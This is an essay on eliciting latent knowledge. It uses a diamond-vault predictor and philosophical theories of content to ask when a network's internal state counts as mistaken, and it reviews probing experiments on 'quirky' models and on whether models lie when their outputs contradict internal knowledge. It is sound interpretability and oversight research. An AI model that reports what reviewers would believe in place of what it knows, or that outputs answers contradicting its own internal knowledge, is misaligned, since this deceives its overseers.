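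Because of this freedom, training can produce an unintended reporter by accident. Developers score a reporter by comparing its answers with a human teacher's. Logicians call a sentence true under an interpretation if it is true when each word stands for what the interpretation assigns to it. Many interpretations often make the same list of sentences true, and one of them might connect the word "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs. If the teacher sometimes makes mistakes, an interpretation that makes those mistakes true will score better than the intended one.

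When a human translator makes a mistake, speakers of either language can object. The reporter lacks this protection because the predictor gives no signal when the reporter misinterprets it.

A reporter could first work out the teacher's likely answer and then build an interpretation that makes it true. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic has some interpretation that makes all of them true. Finding such an interpretation inside a particular network is harder, because the network must contain enough suitable parts. But it is easy for a reporter that is allowed to choose a new interpretation for every question.

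The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the general argument about human language in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Suppose a house has a diamond on a pedestal and an egg in a basket, and we reinterpret "the diamond" to refer to the egg and "the egg" to refer to the diamond. To compensate, we also reinterpret "is on" so that it applies to the egg wherever it used to apply to the diamond, and vice versa. "The diamond is on the pedestal" is now about the egg, but it is still true because "is on" now holds between the egg and the pedestal. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value if we adjust the remaining words in the same way. Putnam concluded that the truth of our sentences can't by itself determine what our words refer to.

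The most common reply is that words also need the right causal connection to things. People learned to say "diamond" by dealing with diamonds, not eggs. Putnam answered that this just adds another sentence to the theory, and that one could reinterpret the word "cause" along with the rest. His critics respond that the causal connection itself determines reference, whether or not anyone has a correctly interpreted sentence about it.

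For the vault, the critics' reply seems good enough to exclude eggs, because developers can place a diamond in front of the camera and see which node responds. They can also tell the human simulator apart from a translator by checking which node responds when someone tampers with the camera. But replicas switch on the diamond node just as diamonds do, so an appeal to causes brings back the disjunction problem, and developers still can't tell the reporters apart when a replica fools the predictor.

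David Lewis defended another reply in the 1980s, that some properties are more natural than others and the correct interpretation favors the natural ones. "Diamond" would then be a better interpretation than "diamond or replica", because diamonds share a chemical structure and the mixed group doesn't. This reply would also restore error in the fooled case. However, developers need a way to measure naturalness in a network, and simplicity is an imperfect substitute. Christiano and colleagues point out that a direct translator becomes more complex as the predictor's concepts get further from the human's, for instance if the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields and the question is how many people are in a room. A simplicity rule may then select the wrong reporter.

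A more practical restriction is to require one dictionary for all scenes and questions. Christiano and colleagues imagine a translator that detects a diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal. A predictor with 1,500 two-valued nodes would have 1,124,250 possible tests of this form, one for each pair of nodes. If an irrelevant test matches each label with probability 1/2, about 1,098 such tests would match every label on 10 scenes by chance. The expected number falls to about 1 with 20 scenes and about 0.001 with 30.

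So more data rules out dictionaries of limited size that match the labels by accident. It doesn't help if the dictionary can grow with the data, or if the match has a systematic cause. For example, a test for things that look like diamonds will match the labels if the training scenes contain no replicas, or if the labellers don't notice them.

### Maps that fit any network

Intervening on a network as well as observing it might narrow the possible interpretations of it. Researchers do this with causal abstraction, a method for checking whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines how much researchers can conclude from this method.

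Suppose the proposed algorithm has a variable for tampering. Researchers run the network on scene A, without tampering, and on scene B, with tampering, and record the activations hA and hB. An alignment map φ rewrites these activations in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to carry the tampering variable. The researchers copy those coordinates from B into A, convert the result back into activations, and let the network finish:

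h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(hA) with the tampering coordinates taken from φ(hB))

The test succeeds if the output matches the algorithm's output when its own tampering variable changes in the same way. The share of successes measures how well the algorithm fits the network.

Choosing φ means choosing the vehicle. Sutter and colleagues list three views about where a network stores information, which are in specific neurons, in linear subspaces (sets of directions formed from weighted combinations of neurons), or in arbitrary nonlinear arrangements. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, if φ can be arbitrarily complex, it can map any network perfectly to any algorithm. Roughly, the assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the activations can produce every output.

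They also tested randomly initialized language models, which had not learned anything. The maps scored 100% on a task that involves working out which person in a sentence receives something, so a perfect score doesn't show that the network represents people or receiving. This result is in one way more worrying than Putnam's argument, because the maps had to predict the effects of interventions and not just make a list of sentences true.

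Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, which suggests that the map's complexity gives some evidence about what a network has learned. But they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy.

Allowing only linear maps blocks their general result, but it doesn't guarantee a genuine vehicle. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable researchers are looking for. In a grammar test, a somewhat more flexible map found a spurious pathway by which the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. In the vault, an apparent tampering node might likewise be a combination of unrelated features that happens to produce the expected outputs. Finding such a parasite doesn't show that the real variable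 is missing, because the network may represent it nonlinearly, as *Parasite Features* notes.

If developers find the predictor's nodes, they can compare reporters without a theory of content. They could switch on the tampering node while keeping the predicted image the same, and ask whether anyone touched the camera. The direct translator's answer would change, but the human simulator's would not. They could also make the recorded glint duller while leaving the diamond node on. The direct translator would still say "yes", while the reporter trained on true labels would switch to "no".

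These tests show which parts of the predictor a reporter depends on, but not whether the direct translator's "yes" in the fooled case reports a mistaken belief. It does if the diamond node means "diamond", but not if the node means "diamond or replica". The tests can't distinguish these meanings because the reporter reads the same node and gives the same answer under both.

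## Which theories of content allow the predictor to be mistaken?

Whether the diamond node means "diamond" or "diamond or replica" depends on which theory of content is correct. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), which asks how the internal states of AI models could be about anything, treats the possibility of error as part of what makes a state a representation. Most theories allow some errors, but the fooled case is harder to count as one, because the replica looks just like a diamond on camera. Let N again be the state in which the diamond node is on. The predictor is mistaken only if N is false when this replica causes it.

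Two simple proposals fail to count the predictor as mistaken when it takes a replica for a diamond. The first is Stampe's appeal to normal conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with good light and a clear view. This excludes a fox seen at dusk, but not a replica that passes for a diamond in perfect light. The second counts a state as false when it leads to prediction error, an idea close to the theory discussed in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020). Under this proposal, the predictor is not mistaken as long as the replica produces the images that a diamond would.

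### Content from the learning period

Dretske's early answer was that a state gets its content from the job it acquired during learning. He compares the state to blue ink on a map, which means water because mapmakers use it to carry that information, and still means water when a careless mapmaker puts it in the wrong place. For example, a teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects her until a state in her head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If she later sees an airplane and says "bird", the same state has occurred with the same content, so her belief is false.

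The predictor's training plays the role of the lessons. If every stone in the training footage was a diamond, N developed to carry the information that a diamond is there. A replica shown after training causes N to occur with that same content, so the predictor is mistaken.

Fodor replied that merely possible causes count here too. If a student who has just learned to recognize dogs mistakes a fox for one, the same fox would have triggered the same state just before the lessons ended. What she learned therefore fits "dog or fox" as well as it fits "dog". Appealing to her teacher's intention to teach "dog" would make the content depend on that intention, and the theory was supposed to explain content without assuming anything that already has content. The predictor has no such teacher, because nobody labels the stones during its training.

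(Fodor also complained that learning has no clear end. This matters less for a neural network, because developers stop changing its weights on a particular day, although they may start again later.)

Dretske discusses a related worry, that a child who is taught "water" might learn "contains oxygen" instead, since all water contains oxygen. He replies that she doesn't respond to rust or air, which contain oxygen but aren't water, and that her concept depends on the properties that cause her response. This reply works for oxygen, but the same test counts against him in the vault. The predictor does respond to replicas, which suggests that it learned to respond to the look they share with diamonds.

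The philosopher Jesse Prinz's theory, which Artiga (2012) describes as a combination of Fodor's and Dretske's, offers a way to resist Fodor's objection. It requires that a concept's content be among the things that actually caused the thinker to acquire the concept. This rules out replicas that would have triggered N but never appeared in training, though not the look of a diamond, which was present in every training scene.

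Both versions also need training footage without replicas. Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 stones that caused N in training were replicas. The probability of a diamond given N was then 0.998. Dretske requires a probability of 1 for information, so N can't have acquired the function of carrying the information that a diamond is there. On Prinz's version, replicas would be among the things that gave the predictor its concept. Developers can't count replicas that nobody noticed, so they might not know whether their predictor makes mistakes about replicas or has an N that is true of them.

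### Dependence between causes

Fodor's own answer does without learning. Foxes make people think of dogs only because dogs do, whereas dogs would still make people think of dogs if nobody ever confused the two again. He called this asymmetric dependence. Applied to the predictor, the theory says that N means "diamond" if three conditions hold:

- It is a law that diamonds cause N.
- Anything else that causes N does so only because diamonds do, and diamonds don't cause N only because the other thing does.
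- The dependence holds at a single time, whichever connection came first.

The last condition rules out cases like Pavlov's dog, which salivates at a bell only because food made it salivate earlier. Salivation doesn't mean food in the way a thought does. So training logs can't establish the dependence. If N responded to diamonds from the 10,000th training step and to replicas only from the 50,000th, that would show how the predictor developed but not what its present responses depend on.

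A more direct test is to break one connection and see whether the other survives. Suppose the replicas have a slightly dull glint, and developers make two edited copies of the predictor. With invented results:

| Predictor | Diamonds that switch N on | Dull replicas that switch N on |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 90% |
| Copy edited to ignore dull replicas | 96% | 4% |
| Copy edited to ignore diamonds | 3% | 5% |

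One would expect this pattern if N means "diamond". Diamonds still trigger N when replicas no longer do, but replicas stop triggering it when diamonds do. However, the developers could have edited the last copy so that N stopped responding only to bright stones. Dull replicas would then still have triggered N even though diamonds didn't. Both edits break the connection with diamonds, and the theory needs a reason to prefer one of them. Choosing the smallest change to the weights would be a natural rule, but there are many ways to measure the size of a change, and it's unclear what any of them has to do with meaning.

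A perfect replica produces the same pixels as a diamond, so no edit to how N responds to footage can separate the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once couldn't distinguish and called "jade". Neither could trigger the thought unless the other could too, so the dependence is symmetric and the thought can't mean either one. *meaning and mental representation 24* (2007), a set of reading notes on a book by Robert Cummins, gives a version with mice and shrews. Shrews might stop making people think of mice because things that look like mice no longer did, and then mice wouldn't make people think of mice either.

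The encyclopedia argues that the theory can't explain how "jade" means jade, since the law about jade in general breaks when the law about either mineral does. The same problem would keep N from meaning even "diamond or replica", so N would have no content and couldn't be false.

The connection between diamonds and N can also be broken in more than one place. If diamonds started to look like coal, they would no longer switch N on, but a replica with the old look still would. Diamonds and replicas both switch N on through the pixels, so if a single pattern of pixels always came between diamonds and N, Fodor's conditions would make N mean that pattern. If many patterns can switch N on, breaking one pattern's connection to N leaves the others intact, and there may be no fundamental connection to give N a content.

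Finally, researchers can switch N on by writing a value into the network, as a surgeon could trigger a thought with an electrode. This would work even if diamonds didn't cause N, which violates the second condition. Fodor restricts his theory to an "intact" thinker, which would exclude the electrode. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out, an intact thinker is presumably one whose parts are functioning properly, so the theory may need an account of functions after all.

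### Content from functions

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explain content in terms of functions. On the usual account, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its type did that explains why it exists now. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is their function. A heart that has stopped still has this function, so a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. If N has the function of indicating diamonds, it fails when a replica switches it on, and that failure is a misrepresentation.

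Several writers treat a network's training as a kind of selection, even though a network has no ancestors. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares weight settings that reduce the loss with traits that help an animal reproduce, since both tend to persist. It notes that mutations are random while training moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss, but argues that both processes make clear what counts as normal and abnormal pursuit of a goal. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise considers training history as what determines when a language model's behavior counts as successful.

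The dialogue *misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part i* concludes that people who study the insides of networks would need to know what training optimized an activation to do, because the activation's correlations in the finished network don't separate its errors from its content. A reader objects that training may not optimize any particular component for a simple purpose. A network could recognize objects perfectly if it had enough components that each respond to an odd mixture, such as horses, cows at night and tarantula legs. Gradient descent does adjust individual components, but in ways that improve the output as a whole.

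*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) adds that teleosemantics explains which content a state has within a system that already uses such states, but not how such a system first arises. In the vault example, even if later parts of the network use N to forecast footage, we would still have to find out what N's function is.

Dretske's 1986 paper "Misrepresentation" shows why it is difficult for a theory of content to allow for mistakes. Some ocean bacteria die in oxygen-rich water and contain tiny magnets that steer them along the earth's magnetic field, down towards sediment without oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. If the function of their internal magnets is to indicate oxygen-free water, the magnets have misrepresented where it is. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have indicated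 it correctly. The bacteria's history supports both descriptions, because they reached safety by following the field.

The replica corresponds to the bar magnet. The predictor is mistaken if N's function is to indicate diamonds, but N has worked correctly if its function is to indicate scenes that look as if they contain a diamond.

Dretske suggested that a creature has a determinate content only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. A predictor might learn to switch N on after seeing the stone, after seeing it scratch glass, or after reading a jeweller's label on it. Diamonds would be a better candidate than any single image for what all these routes detect. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list of routes is finite, and a state could have the function of indicating that something on the list has occurred. For a predictor, the list is complete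 when its developers stop training it. If the training footage shows stones only at rest on a pedestal, all the routes rely on appearance, so replicas can switch N on too.

### The frog and the loss function

Teleosemantic theories disagree about what a frog's visual state represents when the frog snaps at a small pellet. Ruth Millikan determines a state's content by looking at its "consumer", which is whatever uses the state to perform its own function. The consumer of the frog's visual state is the system that catches prey. Snapping at a small dark thing helped ancestral frogs only when the thing was food, so on Millikan's view the state means "frog food" and the frog is wrong about the pellet.

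Karen Neander looks instead at what the visual system evolved to respond to. A frog's eyes and brain have no way to detect nutrients, so evolution can't have selected them for responding to nutrients. On her view, the content is roughly "small, dark, moving thing", and the frog is right about the pellet. But a frog with a certain kind of brain damage is mistaken when it tries to catch an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark. Neander argues that this content also fits better with how scientists explain frog vision.

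Millikan's and Neander's theories disagree about the frog but would probably give the same verdict on the predictor. For Millikan, the consumer of N is the part of the network that turns it into forecast footage, and that part succeeds when the footage is accurate. A perfect replica gives the network the same low loss as a diamond, whereas a pellet doesn't feed a frog. Diamonds were present for 9,980 of the 10,000 past successes in the earlier example, but replicas would have made those forecasts just as successful, so the success didn't require diamonds. For Neander, the network is sensitive to how the stone looks and not to what it's made of. On both theories, N means something like "diamond-looking thing", so the predictor isn't mistaken.

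On Neander's theory, N would at least be about an object and not about pixels. She adds that if a system evolved to respond to an object by responding to the light it reflects, the content is the object and not the light. The predictor responds to pixels partly to keep track of the stone. Even if it keeps track of the stone only to forecast more pixels, those later pixels can't be the content, because they can't have caused N.

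Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that theories like Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's have difficulty allowing for representations that are always wrong in the same way, and counts this as a major consideration against them. For example, objects might turn out to have no colors, in which case our experiences of color would always be wrong in the same way. A replica that fools the predictor every time is a similar case on a small scale. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, many philosophers have tried to solve the frog problem, but the consensus seems to be that none of their suggestions is convincing.

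### Training that rewards more than images

If selection determines content, developers can influence it by changing what they select for. Suppose a company trains ten predictors, uses each in a vault for a year, and keeps the three whose vaults still contain their diamonds when a jeweller inspects them. Real diamonds are then part of the reason these predictors are still in use. On a theory like Millikan's, there is a case for saying that N has the function of indicating diamonds and misrepresents replicas.

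The case isn't strong, because the company selected whole predictors. It might have kept a predictor for forecasting fires well, even if N made no difference. And if a replica can fool the jeweller too, selecting predictors by inspection favours those that predict what will pass, whether it is real or a replica.

Human feedback could make matters worse. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* describes how developers fine-tune some language models with a reward model that stands in for human reviewers. If developers fine-tuned the predictor to produce footage that reviewers rate as accurate, fine-tuning would preserve the states that helped to satisfy reviewers. N might then mean "a person would see a diamond here", which is true in the fooled case. A faithful translation of N would give the human simulator's answer.

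David Papineau's version of teleosemantics ties the content of beliefs to the success of actions. The desire for food has the function of getting us food. When this desire and a belief together send us to the fridge, the belief is true if there is food in the fridge, because otherwise going there would not satisfy the desire. His chapter *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies similar reasoning to monkeys' alarm calls, whose content depends on the circumstances in which the listeners' response would be appropriate.

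For the vault, this raises the question of whose goal counts. The owner wants to keep the diamond, and a plan based on N achieves that only if the diamond is really there. The search procedure selects plans whose predicted footage looks good, and a replica is enough for that. The predictor was built to serve the search, which was built to serve the owner, so one could defend either goal as the one that counts.

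Another difficulty is that functions depend on history. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses Donald Davidson's Swampman, an imaginary creature that forms by chance and matches a person molecule for molecule. It has no ancestors, so teleosemantics seems to imply that its thoughts have no content. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that a new Swampman would at first have no settled contents.

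Two predictors could have identical weights even though one was trained only on footage and the other was selected through reliable inspections of real diamonds. They would produce the same states and forecasts, but teleosemantics might imply that only the second is mistaken about a replica. A reporter that reads only the state would give the same answers for both, so it would mistranslate one of them. Developers would therefore have to take the training history into account when they design the reporter. This doesn't refute the theory, since the marks on a fuel gauge also get their meaning from past decisions.

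A comment on *misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part i* suggests looking instead at whether a state is later corrected. If your "horse" state responds to a cow at night, a friend points out the horns, and the state stops responding to such cows, then it was malfunctioning when it responded to the first one. Under this proposal, whether the predictor is mistaken today depends on whether anyone will catch the replica and retrain the predictor. That seems wrong, because the predictor's mistake matters most when nobody ever discovers the theft.

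### What the predictor goes on to forecast

On other theories, what a state means depends on how the system uses it, particularly on what the system infers from it. Another reader of the same dialogue applies this to the cow at night. If the observer confidently expects a flashlight to reveal a horse, she was mistaken in taking the cow for a horse. If she gives brown fur and black-and-white patches a 50% probability each, her state may just mean "horse or cow at night".

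Weighing a diamond serves the same purpose as the flashlight. Diamond has a density of about 3.52 grams per cubic centimeter, so a 2.0-gram stone has a volume of about 0.57 cubic centimeters. Cubic zirconia, a common imitation, has a density of about 5.6 to 6.0. At 5.8, a copy of the same size weighs about 3.3 grams (0.57 × 5.8).

The predictor accepts any plan as input, so developers can give it a plan that puts the stone on a scale and read the forecast without touching the stone. If N meant "diamond or zirconia copy", the predictor should hedge. If it took 25 in 1,000 such stones to be copies, it would give a reading of 3.3 grams a probability of 0.025. If it instead gives that reading a probability of only 0.0001 and puts nearly all the rest on 2.0 grams, it has committed itself to the stone being a diamond. If someone then carries out the plan and the scale shows 3.3 grams, its loss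 is about 9.2 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.0001), compared with about 3.7 for the predictor that hedged.

The forecast has this consequence whether or not anyone weighs the stone. So under a use-based theory, the predictor can be mistaken even when nothing in the footage it actually receives would correct it.

A critic can accept that the predictor is mistaken but attribute the mistake to a different belief. Perhaps N means only "diamond-looking thing", which is true of the stone, and the predictor also falsely believes that diamond-looking things of this size weigh 2.0 grams. The forecast would be the same. But on the critic's account, the predictor has no belief about whether the stone is a diamond, so a direct translator would have none to report.

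One forecast can't settle this, but connected forecasts can help, such as those about the glass plate and the spring scale. If the scale reads 3.3 grams, a predictor that had taken the stone for a diamond should also become less sure of its other forecasts about the stone.

A theory on which forecasts determine content also needs a way to pick out which forecasts do so. If all of them do, a predictor that expected diamonds to melt in boiling water would have a concept of something else rather than a false belief about diamonds. Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised this kind of objection to theories on which a concept's meaning depends on its connections with other concepts. They argued that either every connection matters on such theories, or the theories need a principled way to pick out the ones that do.

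In practice, it may be enough to choose the content that best fits the predictor's forecasts. Suppose developers find 50 tests in which diamonds and zirconia copies behave differently, and the predictor's forecasts match the behavior of diamonds in 48. "Diamond" then explains the pattern much better than "zirconia" or a mixture of both, and the two remaining forecasts look like false beliefs about diamonds. The theory has no exact threshold for how good the fit must be, so there will be borderline cases.

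The method can separate only things that the predictor expects to behave differently. Moissanite, another imitation, has a density of about 3.2, so a copy would weigh about 1.8 grams. A forecast that is vague by a few tenths of a gram wouldn't rule it out. A laboratory-grown diamond of the same size weighs as much as a mined one. If a thief left one, N would be true if it meant "a diamond" but false if it meant "the owner's diamond". To decide between these meanings, developers would need forecasts that depend on which diamond is there, such as what a camera in the thief's car would show.

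A predictor that has never seen anything weighed may give a blurred or arbitrary forecast. Such a forecast doesn't commit the predictor to there being a diamond, so on a use-based theory there may be no fact about which of the two contents N has.

These theories can also be combined with teleosemantics. *The Concept of Representation in ML* concludes that a state's content depends on both what produces the state and what the system is set up to do with it. For a trained network, what the system is set up to do again depends on training. If the training footage often showed stones on scales, the loss would have rewarded the predictor for distinguishing diamonds from zirconia, and on both approaches the predictor would be mistaken if a heavy replica switched N on.

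### The beliefs that make the best sense of the system

Some philosophers start with the whole system rather than its states. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes through theories of belief in order of how much internal structure they require, and finds that on almost all of them, AI agents built on language models can have beliefs. Dispositionalism requires relatively little. In Robert Stalnaker's version, you believe something, roughly, if you are disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. Suppose we treat the predictor as wanting accurate forecasts. A forecast of 2.0 grams would satisfy that desire if the stone were a diamond but not if it were zirconia, which is a reason to say the predictor believes the stone is a diamond.

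Interpretationists, including Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has whatever beliefs the best overall interpretation attributes to it. A good interpretation is charitable, which seems to make it harder to count the predictor as mistaken, because the disjunctive reading makes more of its beliefs true.

Suppose N occurs on 1,000 occasions, 975 with a diamond and 25 with a zirconia copy. Someone weighs the stone each time, and the predictor always forecasts 2.0 grams. The errors under each interpretation are:

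| N means | False beliefs about the stone | Wrong forecasts of its weight | False general beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Diamond" | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| "Diamond or zirconia copy" | 0 | 25 | 1 (that copies also weigh 2.0 grams) |

An interpreter who only counted errors would choose the disjunction, because it yields 26 errors instead of 50. Weighing the errors doesn't help, because one false general belief can replace 25 mistakes about particular stones.

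But none of the three philosophers treated charity as a matter of counting true beliefs. For Davidson, broad agreement between an interpreter and a subject provides the background for recognizing errors, and it doesn't require us to explain them all away. Lewis (1974) asked interpreters to ascribe the beliefs that the subject ought to have given its evidence. The fooled predictor's evidence is footage of what looks like a diamond in a vault where such things are nearly always diamonds. Someone with that evidence would reasonably conclude that a diamond is there. The disjunctive reading instead gives the predictor an opinion about how much zirconia copies weigh, although the predictor has no evidence about such copies. Lewis's version of charity therefore favors ascribing the false belief that a diamond is there, because the predictor's evidence supports it, over ascribing a true belief that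 the evidence doesn't support.

This argument is convincing when the predictor's forecasts fit diamonds but not copies. If no forecast distinguishes the two, "diamond" and "diamond-looking thing" can be equally good interpretations of what the predictor represents. Davidson and Dennett accept that several interpretations may sometimes be equally good, and that nothing further decides between them.

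Dennett's example is a soft-drink machine built to accept American quarters. It makes a mistake when it accepts a metal slug. Someone moves the machine to Panama, where quarter-balboas trigger the same internal state, and people there use it because it accepts them. Accepting a quarter-balboa, which would have been a mistake in the United States, is now what the machine is for. Dennett sees no deeper fact about what the state "really" means, and he thinks the same is true of people.

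If a film studio used the same predictor to look after props, it would be right about the replica, because the studio only cares how the stone looks, but in the owner's vault it would be wrong. The predictor can therefore be mistaken in the fooled case, but the standard comes from the owner's purposes. Reporting the error would tell her that a detector she relies on for diamonds has fired when there was no diamond. That's useful, although it tells her less about the predictor's own picture of the world than a mistaken forecast of the stone's weight does.

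An interpretation also doesn't directly identify where in the network a belief is, and a reporter needs a location to read it from. Developers would need to find a state that is present when the predictor makes its diamond-like forecasts and whose removal changes those forecasts.

### The verdicts compared

Philosophers still disagree about how much these theories have achieved. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* describes a conversation with three philosophers who had ties to Rutgers University, where Fodor taught. They said the accepted wisdom there was that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The post's writer had thought that Dretske, Millikan and Fodor made important progress.

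In the vault example, use-based theories have a practical advantage, because developers can test the predictor's forecasts even if they know little about its training. The other theories often depend on facts that are hard to find out, such as how many unnoticed replicas the training footage contained.

| Theory | Is the predictor mistaken in the fooled case? | What one needs to know about it |
|---|---|---|
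| Learning period | Yes, if no replicas caused N in training and only actual causes count | Everything that caused N in training, including replicas nobody noticed |
| Asymmetric dependence | No, if the replica is perfect; possibly, if it has a flaw the predictor registers | Whether each cause still works when the other stops, and which way of stopping it counts |
| Dretske's 1986 theory | Only if N can occur by several routes that point to diamonds and not just to their look | How many ways of detecting a diamond it has learned, and whether it can learn more |
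| Millikan's and Papineau's theories | No, if only accurate images mattered to selection; possibly, if real diamonds did | The training loss, how developers chose among predictors, and whose goals count |
| Neander's theory | No, if N responds only to the stone's look | Which features training selected N to respond to |
| Use-based theories | Yes, if its forecasts fit a diamond and not a replica | Its forecasts for weighing and similar tests, and how they change together |
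| Interpretationism | Probably, if its forecasts favor "diamond"; otherwise it may depend on the owner's purposes | Its evidence, its whole pattern of forecasts, and what people use it for |

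## Do experiments test for reports of belief or reports of truth?

The fooled predictor is a hard case because theories of content disagree about what it believes, but experimenters can choose easier cases. If a language model has learned from forged documents that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, its belief is fairly clear, and it is false because the usual temperature is 350°F. A method that reads the model's beliefs should return 450°F. Many experiments on ELK include no cases like this and score a method by how often it returns the true answer.

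Such scores can mislead. Suppose a model has the right belief on 870 of 1,000 questions and a wrong one on the other 130. A perfect direct translator matches the truth 870 times. A method that matches it 900 times scores higher, but it must have contradicted the model's beliefs on at least 30 questions. Even a method that scores exactly 870 may not be reporting the model's beliefs. It could correctly answer all 130 questions the model is wrong about and 740 of the others, contradicting the model's beliefs on 260 questions.

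### What a discriminating test needs

To distinguish a direct translator from a truth reporter, a test needs questions on which the model's belief is false. The experimenter also has to know that belief independently of the method under test, such as from the model's training data or its behavior on related tasks. Otherwise a false answer could be either a faithful report of the model's mistake or the method's misreading of what the model believes.

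With the human simulator included, there are three reporters to distinguish, and at least two of them must give the same answer to any yes/no question. A test made of yes/no questions therefore needs some where the model is wrong and others where the model is right but people are wrong, as in the tampering case. A question with a numerical answer can distinguish all three reporters at once.

The cleanest design changes the model's belief and leaves the world alone. The experimenter asks about the same fact before and after the model trains on the forged documents. In this invented example, the people whom the human simulator imitates think that cakes bake at 375°F:

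| Model | Truth reporter | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forged documents | 350°F | 350°F | 375°F |
| After the forged documents | 350°F | 450°F | 375°F |

Only the direct translator's answer changes.

### Tests that score against the truth

The best-known experiment on eliciting latent knowledge changes what a model outputs. In 2023, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* fine-tuned eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model gives the answers it learned from correct labels when the prompt contains the name "Alice", and makes a systematic mistake when the prompt contains "Bob". In the addition questions with "Bob", the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In the geography questions with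 "Bob", it places a city in the Northern Hemisphere whenever the city lies east of Greenwich.

The researchers trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions. They then tested the probes on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing yields 0.5. To compare methods, they calculated how much of a gap each probe closed:

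gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling of 0.87 comes from a probe trained on the correct labels in Alice's contexts, and the floor of 0.53 comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. The best kind of probe reached 0.79, which recovered 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

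So the correct answer can often still be read from inside a model that outputs Bob's wrong one. A reporter that repeated the output would score badly, as would a human simulator if Bob stands for the mistaken human. But a truth reporter and a direct translator would get the same score wherever the model has the right answer internally, which is not a drawback in an experiment meant to recover the truth.

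A probe that reports the model's beliefs and one that reports the truth would score differently only on questions that the model gets wrong even in Alice's contexts. The ceiling of 0.87 suggests there are some. The formula allows for these questions on average, but a probe still loses points on each one where it correctly reads the model's mistake.

It is also doubtful that the quirky models have Bob's false beliefs. In several of the question sets, the question is whether Bob *thinks* that a city is in the Northern Hemisphere. A model that answers "yes" may be correctly reporting what Bob thinks while having a true belief about where the city is. This resembles the vault's predictor keeping a record of what the guard believes.

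Later work scores methods the same way. *MechELK* (2026) tests a newer method on three open models, using 1,200 questions with quirky models and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that models trained on human text tend to answer falsely. Its elicitation accuracy is the share of answers that match the ground truth. A model may believe some of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA asks about. A direct translator would lose points for reporting those beliefs, and a human simulator would lose points for repeating the same misconceptions, so we couldn't tell from a low score which of the two the method had found.

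### When a probe and an answer disagree

A probe sometimes gives the right answer when the model's own output is wrong, and some researchers have concluded that the model is lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, checked this explanation with two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. These are the results for GPT-J:

| Method | Yes/no questions from web searches | Science exam questions | Crowdsourced factual claims |
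|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| A linear probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| A weighted average of both | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

If the model knew the truth and said something else, the probe should be confidently right while the model's answer is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues found a significant number of these cases only among the crowdsourced claims. Most disagreements occurred where the probe or the model was uncertain. On the other two datasets, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Averaging the probe and the model also worked better than using either alone, so each had information that the other lacked.

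The probe's higher accuracy doesn't make it a better guide to belief. The probe was trained on thousands of correct labels and the model wasn't, which may account for much of the probe's advantage. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers too, its own answers became 6.9% more accurate than the probe on the science questions and 4.0% more accurate on the crowdsourced claims, though the probe stayed 1.7% ahead on the web questions.

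A truth reporter would score 100% on all three sets. The experiment can't show what a direct translator would score, because it has no separate record of what the models believed. The human simulator's score would depend on how well people answer the questions. A result of 71% could come from a good reading of a model that is often mistaken or a poor reading of a model that is usually right.

### Accuracy as a condition on belief

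There is nevertheless a reason to demand some accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements that an internal state should meet, to a sufficient degree, before anyone treats it as a belief:

- **Accuracy.** The state has to match the truth reasonably often on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** Sentences with the same meaning should get the same verdict, and a sentence and its negation should get opposite ones. Degrees of belief should roughly obey the laws of probability.
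- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state has to work across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- **Use.** The model has to use the state, along with other information, in working out what to output.

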